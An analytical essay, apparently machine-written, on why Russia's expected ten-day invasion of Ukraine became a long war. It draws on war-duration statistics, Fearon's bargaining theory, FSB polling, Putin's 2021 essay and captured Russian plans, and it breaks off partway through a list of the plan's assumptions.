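# Why Russia's Expected Short War in Ukraine Became a Long One, and How Leaders Misjudge the Length of Wars

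## What a short-war expectation is, and why such errors need explaining

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its planners planned to overrun the country in about ten days, and many Western officials and analysts also expected Kyiv, the capital, to fall quickly. On 5 December 2026 the invasion was in its 1,746th day, and the two armies were still fighting along a front that had moved little since late 2022.

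A short-war expectation is a belief, held before a war or early in it, that the war will be decided within days, weeks or a few months. Germany in 1914 is the best-known case, though historians dispute how far its general staff shared the belief. Other cases are the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939, Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980 and the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026. Such a belief can be false optimism, an estimate of one's chances, or of a war's cost or length, that is more favourable than the available evidence supports. But a government can make a sensible forecast and be unlucky, so a long war does not by itself show that the people who expected a short one misjudged the evidence.

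### The war since 2014

Fighting in Ukraine began before the 2022 invasion. In November 2013 the Ukrainian president, Viktor Yanukovych, suspended talks on closer ties with the European Union and turned back towards Moscow, which set off months of mass protest in Kyiv. He fled in February 2014. Russian special forces seized Crimea, and Russia annexed it after a disputed referendum on 16 March. In April Russian-backed separatists declared independence in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. According to the World Economic Forum's *A timeline of Ukraine's turbulent history since independence* (2022), fighting continued there sporadically into 2022 despite frequent ceasefires.

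American intelligence detected a new Russian build-up near Ukraine in October 2021, and Russia invaded four months later. At the height of its gains in 2022, Russia held more than 26% of the country, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group (cited in Michigan Public, 2026). Its drive on Kyiv failed within weeks of the invasion. In September, after a successful Ukrainian counteroffensive, the Kremlin drafted some 300,000 men, which the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL describes as a sign that Moscow meant to continue despite its setbacks.

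The front then became largely static. In February 2026 Russia held just over 19% of Ukraine, including what it had taken in 2014. *Putin has 'not broken' Ukraine in 4 years since Russian invasion* (Novikov, 2026) reported that Russia's army had captured 0.79% of the country in the preceding year. At that pace, capturing the rest would take about a century. The Council on Foreign Relations' *War in Ukraine* puts casualties at more than one million.

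American mediation has not stopped the fighting. Presidents Trump and Putin met in Alaska in August 2025. Later that year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine tentatively accepted a twenty-point American draft that left territory and security guarantees unclear. On 11 June 2026 the invasion outlasted the First World War. Another round of talks, in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, ended without a breakthrough. In early December, Fenbert (2026) wrote in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that the parties had set no date for the next round and that Russia was striking Kyiv daily.

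### What counts as short

In his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a study of why Western experts misjudged the invasion, the British military historian Hew Strachan lists eight assumptions that misled analysts. He puts the short-war illusion first, but he also complains that neither "short" nor "long" is precise, and asks whether analysts expected three days, three months or three years.

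Strachan's main comparison is the First World War, which lasted just over four years. It was shorter than the Second World War, which he counts from 1937, and the recent wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and far shorter than the Thirty Years' War. People remember the First World War as long because it did not end by Christmas 1914, as the men who marched off that summer had hoped.

The length of a war also depends on when it is considered to start and end. Strachan points out that Russia and Ukraine were already in the ninth year of their war by February 2022, and it was long by most standards before the invasion began. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs instead divides a longer war into shorter ones, treating the Second World War in Europe as a series of separate campaigns. The longest, between Germany and the Soviet Union, lasted a little under four years, from June 1941 to May 1945, and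 the invasion of Ukraine outlasted it in January 2026.

Strachan's more useful observation is that few people in a war expect it to end tomorrow, but most hope that something will end it within six months or so. In the autumn of 2022, some hoped that Putin was fatally ill or that Russia would have another revolution. People postpone such hopes from one season to the next, and the short periods they expect add up to a long war. Méheut (2026), in *The New York Times*, quoted a Ukrainian serviceman who had thought the war would last two or three years before the politicians came to some understanding. In November 2026, right after fruitless talks in Abu Dhabi, the Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia said that the sides could reach a resolution before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026).

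The lengths of past wars give a rough yardstick. *Durations of wars* (2026), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, uses the Correlates of War project's scholarly catalogue of armed conflicts to calculate how long wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003 lasted. The median was 139 days and the mean 408. The shortest was the four-day "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, and the longest, at 3,734 days, was the main phase of the Vietnam War. The post found no real trend towards longer or shorter wars over the period.

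Half of these wars ended within five months, so a few months of fighting is not a foolish first guess for a government to make. But a minority of very long wars raises the mean to more than a year, and a planner who looks only at the typical case will miss them. The outlook also worsens as a war goes on. About a third of the wars ended within 74 days. Among the rest, the median total length was 261 days, and one in ten lasted more than 1,752 days, or roughly one in fifteen of all the wars in the list. On 5 December 2026, the invasion of Ukraine was six days short of that mark. If the war is counted from the spring of 2014, it has lasted longer than any war in the data.

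These figures deserve some caution. The blogger describes himself as an interested amateur. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked the catalogue against its own rules and found that more than 30% of its ninety-five wars needed correcting on whether the war took place, who fought in it, who began it or how it ended. The corrections did not cover length, but adding or removing wars would shift the median somewhat.

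An average also leaves out the features that make one war longer than another. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, estimated how different conditions change the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next period. Military strategy, terrain and the two sides' capabilities mattered more than the type of government. Strategic surprise had little effect on average, which casts doubt on plans that rely on surprise to keep a war short.

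### Three errors that can come apart

A government that forecasts a quick victory predicts at least who will win and how long the war will last, and usually also how many lives and how much money it will take. Russia was wrong about all three in 2022. A government can make one of these errors without the others, but people tend to treat them as one because they so often occur together.

Strachan uses the American war in Afghanistan to make a related point. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies quickly took Kabul. The forecast of a quick military success was correct, but an insurgency followed, and the United States acknowledged defeat two decades later. In early 2022 some Western commentators expected the same sequence in Ukraine, with a fast Russian victory over the regular army followed by years of guerrilla war. They were right to expect a long and costly struggle, but Russia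 did not win quickly and the guerrilla war they predicted never came.

Length and losses are more closely related. In the Correlates of War data, longer wars generally killed more soldiers, but wars of similar length differ enormously in deaths. A leader could therefore guess the duration correctly and still be badly wrong about the losses. The distinction matters to the decision to fight because a leader who overrates his chances thinks victory more certain than it is, while one who underrates the length expects the war to take fewer lives and resources than it will. A theory of why states go to war makes it possible to compare the two errors on one scale.

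### Fearon's puzzle

War destroys things that both sides value, and both sides know this beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon argued that this makes war a puzzle, because the two governments could have agreed at the start to whatever settlement the fighting produced and saved the lives and money lost in the war. Showing that one side, or even both, expected to gain more than it would lose therefore does not explain a war. An explanation has to show what kept them from a deal that both would have preferred.

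In Fearon's illustration, two people can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. A fight is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c(A) and c(B) as shares of the stake, the range for A's share runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B). Its width is the two sides' combined cost of war, so a more costly war leaves a wider range of possible settlements.

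If both people feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, meaning that the two sides together expect more from fighting than a settlement could give them. Neither side has to be certain of winning. No settlement is acceptable to both once their expected winnings, before costs, add up to more than $100 plus the joint cost of fighting.

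In an illustrative example, control of Ukraine is worth 1 to each side. Russia puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, and Ukraine puts Russia's chance at 0.5. These estimates differ by 0.3, so at least one must be wrong. Each side loses the equivalent of 0.01 for every month of fighting, so the longer it expects the war to last, the larger its expected losses. Russia will accept no settlement that gives it less than 0.8 minus its expected losses, and Ukraine will concede no more than 0.5 plus its own.

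| Expected length of the war | Least Russia will accept | Most Ukraine will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect 1 month | 0.79 | 0.51 | No deal |
| Both expect 15 months | 0.65 | 0.65 | Break-even |
| Both expect 24 months | 0.56 | 0.74 | A deal exists |
| Russia expects 1 month, Ukraine 24 | 0.79 | 0.74 | No deal |

The disagreement about victory is 0.3 in every row. When both sides expect a month of war, the joint cost is 0.02, far too little to offset that disagreement. When both expect two years, the joint cost is 0.48 and a deal exists. The last row is perhaps the closest to a surprise attack on a country that means to resist. Ukraine expects a long war and would concede a lot to avoid it, but Russia's expectation of a short war is enough on its own to prevent a deal. Russia would have to expect at least six months of fighting for a deal to be possible.

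In practice the two beliefs reinforce each other. A government that thinks its enemy will collapse in ten days will rate its chance of winning high and its costs low, so a single mistake about the enemy makes both estimates too optimistic.

The example depends most on the assumed monthly cost. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of what is at stake, so a people that believes it is fighting for its existence may put the cost of a month of war well below 0.01. If it were 0.002 for each side, both would have to expect more than 75 months of fighting before a deal became possible. A realistic forecast of a long war therefore makes peace easier to reach but does not guarantee it.

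### Why the two sides do not simply compare notes

Fearon did not think that a disagreement about the odds explains a war by itself. Two governments with the same facts and perfect reasoning would reach the same odds. If they disagree for good reasons, at least one must have private information, meaning knowledge of its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. But then each should doubt its own estimate, and both would gain by sharing what they know.

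In Fearon's account, states cannot simply tell each other what they know, because each has reasons to mislead. A state that would give in has every reason to say it will fight, so the other side learns little from hearing it. A strong state may hide its strength to keep the advantage of striking first. Fearon's best example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more than the Russians about Russian weaknesses in the Far East and about how much the Japanese army had improved. Almost all historians of the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done so too. But Japan could not share what it knew. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

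Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot assure the other that it will keep it later. He gives the example of two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can make a believable promise of peace. States face the same problem when striking first brings a large advantage, or when one state is growing stronger and cannot guarantee its restraint once it has grown. They may then fight even if neither hides information and both agree about the odds. The commitment problem does much to explain why the war in Ukraine continued after Russia's first plan failed.

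Expected length also matters for this mechanism. In Fearon's model, no peace can hold by itself if striking first instead of waiting raises a side's chance of winning by more than the joint cost of war. With the costs in the example, an advantage of three percentage points is enough to break the peace if both sides expect a one-month war, but the advantage would have to exceed 48 points if both expect a two-year war.

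Fearon considered a third explanation for war between rational states, that the stake cannot be divided, but found it less convincing. Powell (2006) later argued that even an indivisible stake leaves a range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. That leaves private information and commitment problems as the explanations.

States may not be rational, however. Dominic Johnson, a political scientist at Oxford, argues in *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, that leaders systematically overrate their own power and exaggerate the threats they face. In his view, Russia attacked in 2022 because it exaggerated a danger, and it trusted too much in its ability to remove that danger by force. He cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who found some false optimism about relative power before every major war since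 1740. But a list of wars cannot show how much optimism there was in crises that ended peacefully, so it cannot show how much optimism contributed to the wars.

Fearon's account suggests looking for facts about Ukraine's readiness to fight that Russia had no way of learning in early 2022, while Johnson's suggests looking for available facts that Putin and his intelligence services discounted or never asked for.

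## What Putin and his intelligence services believed about Ukraine

Russia already had some of the facts about Ukraine's readiness to fight before the invasion. In February 2022 the Fifth Service of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the branch that gathers intelligence on neighbouring states, commissioned surveys across Ukraine. Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reported the results early in the war in *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*. The Ukrainian authorities gave them the documents, which is a reason for some caution, although if Kyiv had forged the figures, it would probably have made them more favourable to the Ukrainian president.

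### The FSB's surveys

Most respondents were pessimistic, uninterested in politics and worried most about prices. They trusted the army far more than their political leaders.

| Institution | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Army | 68% |
| Regional and municipal governments | over 40% |
| Police | 28% |
| President | 27% |
| Domestic security services | 23% |
| Parliament | 11% |
| Political parties | 8% |

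About 67% of respondents distrusted the presidency, which Volodymyr Zelensky had held since 2019, though many still preferred him to any other candidate. Forty percent said they would not defend Ukraine, and about half of them said they would "adapt and survive". But 51% thought the army could repel an invasion. Nine in ten knew of the Russian build-up, but most did not think it would necessarily lead to an attack.

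Reynolds and Watling reconstructed how a Russian planner could read these figures. Ukrainians trusted their army most, but Russia expected to destroy it quickly. They had little trust in their politicians, so few would mind if Russia replaced them. The people least willing to fight lived disproportionately in the south and east, and an occupier who kept services running and talked about corruption might win some of them over. The FSB had planned occupation administrations for Kyiv and the regions east of the Dnieper, but for nowhere else west of the river. The article gives the survey results but not what FSB officers wrote to Putin about them. *What Led to Putin's Blunder in Ukraine?* (2023), from Harvard's Russia Matters project, concluded that the FSB either misread the polls or misreported them when it claimed that civilians would welcome Russian soldiers.

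Even before the invasion, the surveys were weak evidence for that claim. If 67% distrusted the presidency and 40% would not defend the country, then at least 27% distrusted the presidency but did not say they would refuse to defend the country. Only about a fifth of respondents said they would adapt. A country can also defend itself with a small minority of its people. Ukraine had roughly 30 million adults, so 1% of them taking up arms would make 300,000 fighters, as many as Russia drafted in September 2022.

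The larger mistake was to treat peacetime answers as a forecast, when most respondents did not expect the event they were asked about. Reynolds and Watling pointed out that bombing, even of military targets only, usually makes civilians hate the attacker, and that military losses can harden a population as long as resistance does not look hopeless. Small early successes, such as the recapture of Antonov airport near Kyiv, therefore mattered more than their military value alone would suggest. Reynolds and Watling had thought the public's confidence in its army was worryingly far from the judgement of professional analysts, but the public turned out to be closer to the truth.

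The FSB was less wrong about people already under Russian occupation. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) found that Russia could recruit enough collaborators to run the areas it occupied. The BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* reported that at least 800 Ukrainian officials went to work for the FSB there, some willingly and some under coercion. So "adapt and survive" may have been an honest answer about life under occupation. But the ten-day plan needed people to behave that way before they were occupied, while their own army was still defending them.

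Russia made a similar mistake about its agents. Its services had recruited senior Ukrainian officials who ran networks of clients, and many of the clients did not know they were working for Moscow. A police officer might sell information to an official in another department for a modest fee and think it harmless. Once he saw that the information could guide Russian tanks into his city, he had reason to stop. Many networks froze or dissolved in the first days. The FSB could have learned from 2014, when, Watling and colleagues add, most of the veterans' groups that Russian services had set up in Ukraine stayed loyal to Kyiv and some of their members joined Ukrainian forces.

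### "One people"

Putin published his view of Ukraine seven months before the surveys, in *On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians*, which appeared on the presidential website on 12 July 2021. He wrote that the two were one people, "a single whole". In his account, Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians descend from Ancient Rus, a medieval state ruled from Kyiv, and share its language and Orthodox faith. He attributed the idea of a separate Ukrainian nation to Polish elites and some local intellectuals, and said that Austria-Hungary then used it for its own ends. He argued that the Bolsheviks turned the idea into a political fact by giving Ukraine its own Soviet republic, with land he regards as historically Russian and a legal right to secede. He called modern Ukraine "entirely the product of the Soviet era" and said Russia "was robbed". OSW's *Putin's article* (2021), an analysis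 from a Warsaw research centre, identified his main claim as the idea that Ukrainians belong inseparably to a "triune Russian nation".

In the essay's softer passages, Putin conceded that part of a people can come to see itself as a separate nation and said that others should respect this, though he then asked on what terms it may leave. The most important passage for a forecast of war comes later, where he claimed, according to the summary in Meduza's *The heirs of ancient Rus* (2021), that the government in Kyiv silenced millions of opponents through intimidation and murder. Someone who believes this will expect those millions to appear once the government is gone. He will also struggle to notice that he is wrong, because he can blame any shortage of pro-Russian Ukrainians on fear.

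Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian oligarch whose daughter is Putin's goddaughter, reportedly assured him that Ukrainians saw themselves as Russian and would greet Russian soldiers with flowers. But the belief that Ukrainians were really Russians does not by itself explain why Putin attacked in 2022. Responsible Statecraft (2022), an American online magazine that favours military restraint, argued that the same belief was part of the reason he did not launch a full invasion in 2014. If he believed many Ukrainians would always identify with Russia, he could wait for them to come back.

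By 2021 Putin had less reason to wait. According to Russia Matters, he had lost hope that the Minsk-2 agreement of 2015 would give Russia's allies in the Donbas a veto over Ukraine's foreign policy. Ukraine was also growing stronger. Its military budget rose from 3% of Russia's in 2013 to 11% in 2020, and its armed forces grew from 15% of the size of Russia's to 23%. This fits Fearon's commitment problem, since a stronger Ukraine could not have assured Moscow that it would stay out of the Western camp. Putin felt he had to act soon to avoid losing Ukraine, and he expected it to be easy because he believed Russians and Ukrainians were one people.

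### Earlier wars and the expected Western response

Putin's earlier uses of force had gone well. Russia beat Georgia in 2008, took Crimea in 2014 and intervened in Syria in 2015. He ordered the Crimean operation against the advice of his military and intelligence chiefs, according to Russia Matters, so its success gave him a reason to discount such advice.

Russia's seizure of Crimea was a bad guide to a war against a country that would resist. In February 2014, eleven Russian attack helicopters and eight large transport aircraft flew into Ukrainian airspace on their way to Crimea. Watling and colleagues, who interviewed a former chief of Ukraine's defence staff, write that Ukrainian air defences let them through only because the General Staff at the time refused to give the order to fire. Russia succeeded because Ukraine did not fight, and the planners of the 2022 invasion assumed that this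 would happen again on a far larger scale.

Western governments had done little to discourage him either. *Inside Vladimir Putin's Hall of Mirrors* (Polianskii, 2024), a study of what Putin and other senior Russians said between 2014 and the invasion, argues that they wrongly believed that the West depended on Russia more than Russia depended on the West, and that Ukraine mattered little to Western governments. In 2010 Putin told German investors that if they wanted neither gas nor nuclear power, they would have to heat their houses with firewood, and would need to go to Siberia even for that. Three days before the invasion Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, predicted that Western states would eventually ask to resume relations, as they had after the war in Georgia.

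In trade, Russia depended more on the European Union than the Union did on Russia. Before 2014 the Union accounted for about half of Russia's trade, and Russia for about a tenth of the Union's. But Polianskii grants that the Russians had some grounds for their view. The sanctions imposed after 2014 cost Russia an estimated 2.5 to 3% of its annual output and left its oil and gas industries largely intact. A year after Russia annexed Crimea, European companies agreed to build a second Nord Stream gas pipeline, bypassing Ukraine.

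Official speeches are weak evidence of private belief, because a government that expects sanctions has reason to say they will fail. Better evidence is that Russia left about $300 billion of its reserves where Western governments could freeze them, which they did after the invasion. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said that no one could have predicted this. Polianskii also points to measures that Western governments took before 24 February, including sanctions on nearly 400 people and institutions and Germany's halt to licensing the pipeline. These matter less as missed warnings because they came in the last three days, when the troops were already on the border.

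Putin's beliefs about Ukraine and about the West reinforced each other. If Ukraine collapsed in ten days, Western weapons would arrive too late to matter, and if the West stayed out, Russia could sustain even a somewhat longer war. Polianskii doubts that blunter warnings would have helped, because Russian leaders would probably have read them as a sign that the West feared a break in relations.

### How information reaches a ruler like Putin

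Russia in 2022 was a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one person, rather than a party or a military council, controls policy and appointments. In *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk* (2025), Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London uses selectorate theory to explain how rulers reach that position. The theory holds that leaders stay in power by rewarding a "winning coalition" of insiders. A new leader depends on these insiders and must heed their fear of risk, but one who has spent two decades replacing them with loyalists no longer has to.

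A ruler whom nobody around him can easily remove risks less by failing. He also hears less bad news, because his subordinates owe him their positions and protect themselves by agreeing with him. On 21 February 2022, Putin had his senior officials endorse recognition of the two separatist republics in the Donbas on television, one after another. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's Intelligence Services After the War* describes how Putin told Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the foreign intelligence service (SVR), to speak plainly when he hesitated. Stalin and Saddam Hussein ran broadly similar regimes. Stalin expected Finnish workers not to resist him in 1939, and Saddam's advisers had good reason to keep their doubts to themselves in 1980.

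A ruler can learn very little from the agreement of frightened advisers. Suppose he thinks an invasion is equally likely to succeed or fail. If an honest adviser who is right four times in five says it will succeed, the ruler should raise his estimate of success from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the adviser knows the answer but is frightened, so he says yes whenever the invasion would succeed and nine times in ten when it would fail. His "yes" should raise the estimate only to about 53%. If five frightened advisers all say yes, each deciding separately whether to speak up, the estimate should be about 63%. A ruler who mistakes them for five honest, independent advisers will put it above 99%.

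So flattery misleads a ruler only if he forgets that people are flattering him, and Putin, a former intelligence officer, has more reason than most to remember it. In the example, frightened advisers say no only when the invasion would fail, so a single "no" should count for far more than any number of agreements.

An objection to the timing of the invasion reportedly reached Putin. The Russian services had intended to set off a political crisis in Ukraine beforehand, partly by pressing Zelensky into concessions that would provoke mass protests. He refused, and Western intelligence agencies warned Kyiv about the people involved. According to Watling and colleagues, senior Russian intelligence officials, whom they do not name, then recommended waiting until the summer of 2022. The BBC reported that the head of the SVR asked Putin for more time and that Putin refused. A request for delay is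 a mild objection, since it implies that the plan could work a few months later.

No such warning from the FSB, whose Fifth Service did most of the reporting on Ukraine, has become public. Watling and colleagues conclude that Moscow had told the services to prepare an occupation by a certain date and had not asked them whether it would work. Officers in that position tend to be optimistic, overstate their successes and hide their weaknesses. The services had overestimated the share of their agents who would act when the troops came in. They also compete for Putin's favour by guessing what he wants, and failure does not necessarily end a career. The BBC notes that the general in overall charge of the bungled 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, was later promoted. Former ministers and security chiefs of the Yanukovych government, who had lived in Moscow since 2014, had their own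 motive for encouraging an invasion, as it was their most likely way home.

None of these accounts draws on the reports that Putin read, because nobody outside the Kremlin has them. Watling and his co-authors relied largely on Ukrainian intelligence officials and captured documents. The argument from regime type also calls for caution. Tuncdogan points out that many long-serving rulers avoid risk, especially as they age. In *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2025), a forum of political scientists introduced by J. Patrick Rhamey, Alexander Lanoszka warns against explaining too much by Putin's character, since other autocrats with similar institutions may behave the same way.

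### Warnings in the Russian press

Even if Putin's intelligence services misled him, there were public warnings of a hard campaign. Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian armed forces, collected two of them in RUSI's *Did Russia's General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?*.

On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who had served in the General Staff's main operations directorate, published an article in a military weekly that senior staff officers read. He attacked commentators who promised an easy victory. He wrote that anyone who claimed no one in Ukraine would defend the government knew almost nothing about the country, and he recalled that Moscow had quietly dropped its project for a breakaway "Novorossiya" in 2014 when local people opposed it. He doubted that Russia would control the air, because Ukraine had an air force, unlike Russia's enemies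 in Afghanistan and Chechnya. He expected the West to send weapons on the scale of the American lend-lease programme of the Second World War. He also thought a short war very unlikely, because fighting in large cities favours the weaker army.

Leonid Ivashov, a retired colonel-general, had by then published an open letter to Putin. He predicted thousands or tens of thousands of deaths on each side. Days later he told an officers' assembly that an attack would make Russians and Ukrainians mortal enemies and Russia an outcast under heavy sanctions. But according to Polianskii, Ivashov also said that Europe did not really want to meddle in "our Slavic quarrels", which was one of the beliefs that misled Putin.

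McDermott infers that the General Staff must have considered a long and difficult campaign, since two outsiders could foresee one. That is plausible, but neither outsider took part in the planning, and the General Staff could have studied the danger without Putin hearing much about it. The *Financial Times*, cited by Russia Matters, reported from its own sources that the General Staff and the SVR had expressed doubts.

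Other people worked out what an invasion would involve from open sources. The Russia Matters paper calculated in 2021 that Russia's army outnumbered Ukraine's by about two to one, less than the three-to-one advantage an attacker needs by a common rule of thumb. It predicted a lasting insurgency, estimated that absorbing eastern Ukraine would cost up to $64.5 billion a year, and therefore concluded that Putin would probably not invade. Andrei Kortunov, the head of a Moscow foreign-policy institute, told *The Moscow Times* that the losses would be huge and the gains very limited, and he too saw no grounds to expect an invasion.

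These people were wrong about what Putin would do because they were largely right about the losses an invasion would bring. Their predictions weaken the claim that his intelligence services kept him uninformed, since he could have learned the same things from a newspaper. The claim could still be true if he trusted only his own briefings, though that would have been his choice.

### Deceived, self-deceived or gambling

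The best support for the view that others deceived Putin is his reported remark to the Israeli prime minister, Naftali Bennett, in early March 2022 that the Ukrainians were tougher "than I was told". The remark is second-hand, and it is convenient for Putin because it shifts the blame to the people who briefed him. According to The Cipher Brief, the FSB's Fifth Service sent him a steady flow of inaccurate reports that he "readily accepted", though as a former head of the FSB he might have been expected to be suspicious of them.

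The dates are harder to reconcile with the idea that Putin was deceived. Watling and colleagues believe that the FSB received its order to plan an occupation in July 2021, the month of Putin's essay. Its Ukraine section then grew from about two dozen people to more than 200. The surveys that RUSI's researchers saw date from February 2022, so they may have reassured Putin but cannot have persuaded him to start planning. Earlier surveys might have, because the FSB had been following Ukrainian opinion since 2006.

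Ryuta Ito, a political scientist at Hiroshima University, thinks that Putin deceived himself. Self-deception means dismissing evidence and arguments against what one wants to believe. Ito suggests that humans evolved this habit partly because people who believe their own claims persuade others better. Self-deception leads people to overrate their own group and their control over events, and to underrate their opponents and the dangers. In a 2023 article on "hubris balancing", Ito argues that Putin mistook defensive moves by Ukraine and the West for hostile ones and responded with more force than he could use successfully. In Ito's account, Putin's self-deception deepened and his nationalism became more exclusive in the decade before the invasion, which would explain why he invaded when he did.

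Ito's self-deception argument fits the essay well, particularly its claim about silenced millions. Ito calls his case study only a "plausibility probe", a check on whether an idea is worth testing further. Yet he also treats self-deception as the single essential cause of overconfidence, anger and exclusive nationalism, which is more than one case can support. Putin's confidence looked much the same in Crimea in 2014, where he won. Unless researchers can measure self-deception before they know the outcome, the term risks becoming a label for confidence that turned out badly.

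John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, two American political scientists, argue that Putin's decision to invade was rational. They made the case in *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (UnHerd, 2023), an extract from their book *How States Think*. They judge a decision by how leaders reached it, not by how it turned out. In their view, leaders are rational if they act on a credible theory of how the world works, and a state is rational if its policymakers then settle on a policy through real deliberation. They argue that Putin relied on ordinary balance-of-power theory. In their account, he saw a Ukraine tied to the West as a threat to Russia's existence and tried diplomacy in December 2021, but the United States turned him down. He consulted advisers who shared his fears, and he expected a quick victory, as did American officials.

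The strongest argument that Russia's forecast can be explained without a frightened intelligence service is that American analysts, who had no reason to flatter Putin, also thought Kyiv would fall within days. But the Americans were mainly comparing armies, while Russian planners also counted on Ukrainian officials and civilians to give way, the belief for which they had the worst evidence.

Mearsheimer and Rosato offer little evidence that Moscow deliberated before the invasion. Matt Gluck, in *What Makes a State Rational?* (2023), observes that they rely on a 2008 diplomatic memorandum about Russian hostility to Ukrainian membership of NATO and on Lavrov's assurance that the usual decision-making mechanism had worked. Their own definition of deliberation excludes silencing, coercion and withholding information. They call the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 irrational partly because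 it lacked deliberation, but they apply a less strict test to Moscow. The historian Geoffrey Roberts, in his review of *How States Think* (2024), writes that Stalin at the height of his power deliberated mostly in his own head, with the help of briefings, and doubts that this alone made his foreign policy less rational. Putin might count as rational on this view, but it drops the requirement that others be able to argue back.

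Scholars also dispute whether security was Putin's main motive. *Plan Z*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, examined four points on which security and other motives would lead to different behaviour, and found the evidence on all four hard to reconcile with a Russia mainly seeking security. In Rhamey and colleagues' 2025 forum, Seva Gunitsky argues that blaming NATO for cornering Russia does not even follow from offensive realism, the theory of great-power competition that Mearsheimer made famous. This dispute is of limited help in explaining the length of the war, because balance-of-power theory addresses only whether a Western-aligned Ukraine endangered Russia. Putin could have been right about that danger and still have had no good reason to think that Ukrainians would not fight.

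### Evidence that would separate the three explanations

The most useful document would be the summary of Ukrainian opinion that the Fifth Service sent to Putin. It would show whether his officers deceived him by leaving out the public's trust in the army and the 51% who expected it to hold, or he deceived himself by ignoring those figures. The strongest support for Mearsheimer and Rosato would be minutes of a meeting at which somebody argued that the war could fail or drag on and Putin answered the argument. Polianskii says his own thesis would be undermined by proof that Putin knew how firmly the West would respond and attacked anyway.

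Until such papers appear, the best evidence is how Russia prepared for the possibility that it was wrong. Someone who knows he is gambling takes precautions against losing, but Russia sent its columns in without enough fuel and ammunition for a long campaign and left its central bank reserves exposed to a freeze. Russia Matters infers from the exposed reserves that the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, did not see the freeze coming. According to reports that Polianskii cites, she had warned Putin in the days before the invasion that sanctions could be disastrous. Both may be true if she learned of the plan too late to move the money. The lack of precautions suggests that Putin did not think he was taking much of a risk, which counts against the idea of a calculated gamble.

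It is harder to tell whether Putin was deceived or deceived himself. The order to plan an occupation and the refusal to delay it both came from the top, and warnings had been published. The FSB's optimism probably made Putin surer of a decision he was already moving towards. His later conduct does not settle the question either. He told Bennett within two weeks that the war would be much harder than expected, and he went on fighting. A leader misled by others might be expected to correct his aims quickly once he learned the truth, but he could have other reasons to continue a war that he would not have started.

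## The ten-day plan and its defeat outside Kyiv

The best evidence of what Russia expected from the invasion is a set of orders that Ukrainian forces captured from Russian units. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a RUSI study, uses them to reconstruct the plan. Russia meant to invade over ten days, then occupy the country and annex it by August 2022. Under a captured timetable, the 1st Guards Tank Army was to move on by the tenth day to "blocking and destruction of individual scattered units" of the Ukrainian army. Troops who gathered on the border in autumn 2021 had orders to expect nine months away from their barracks, which also suggests that Russia planned to finish by the summer of 2022.

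The authors call the study testimony and warn against treating it as scholarship. Two of the four, Lieutenant General Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and Oleksandr Danylyuk, helped make Ukraine's decisions during the war. Much of the data came from the Ukrainian General Staff and remains secret, so outsiders cannot check it. But the authors also report Ukrainian mistakes that the General Staff had reason to hide, and a Russian source supports the short timetable. In the first days of the war, the state news agency RIA Novosti accidentally published an article, prepared for 26 February, that celebrated the return of a greater Russia. In *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine 2022*, the Oxford scholar Rob Johnson infers from it that Moscow had hoped to hold Kyiv within two days.

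### The plan and its assumptions

The plan was to open with missile and air strikes on Ukraine's air defences, headquarters, airfields and ammunition depots. The strikes would spare power stations and railways because the occupiers would need them. Russia's special services would kill or capture the country's leaders, while special forces and airborne troops seized the parliament, the central bank, airfields and power stations. Ground forces would advance on Kyiv from Belarus and Russia, break out of Crimea, and encircle the Ukrainian troops in the Donbas, who made up about half of the army.

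After the tenth day the army would mainly support the special services. Russian counter-intelligence had lists that sorted Ukrainians into four groups, from people to kill to people ready to collaborate. Pro-Russian members of the captured parliament would form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance. The new authorities could then cut off electricity, water and money to any region that went on resisting. Zabrodskyi and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the plan:

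1. If the invasion moved fast enough, the response of other countries would not matter.
2. Once Ukraine's leaders had gone, pro-Russian Ukrainians would openly support the occupation.
3. Whoever controlled heating, electricity and money would control the apathetic majority.
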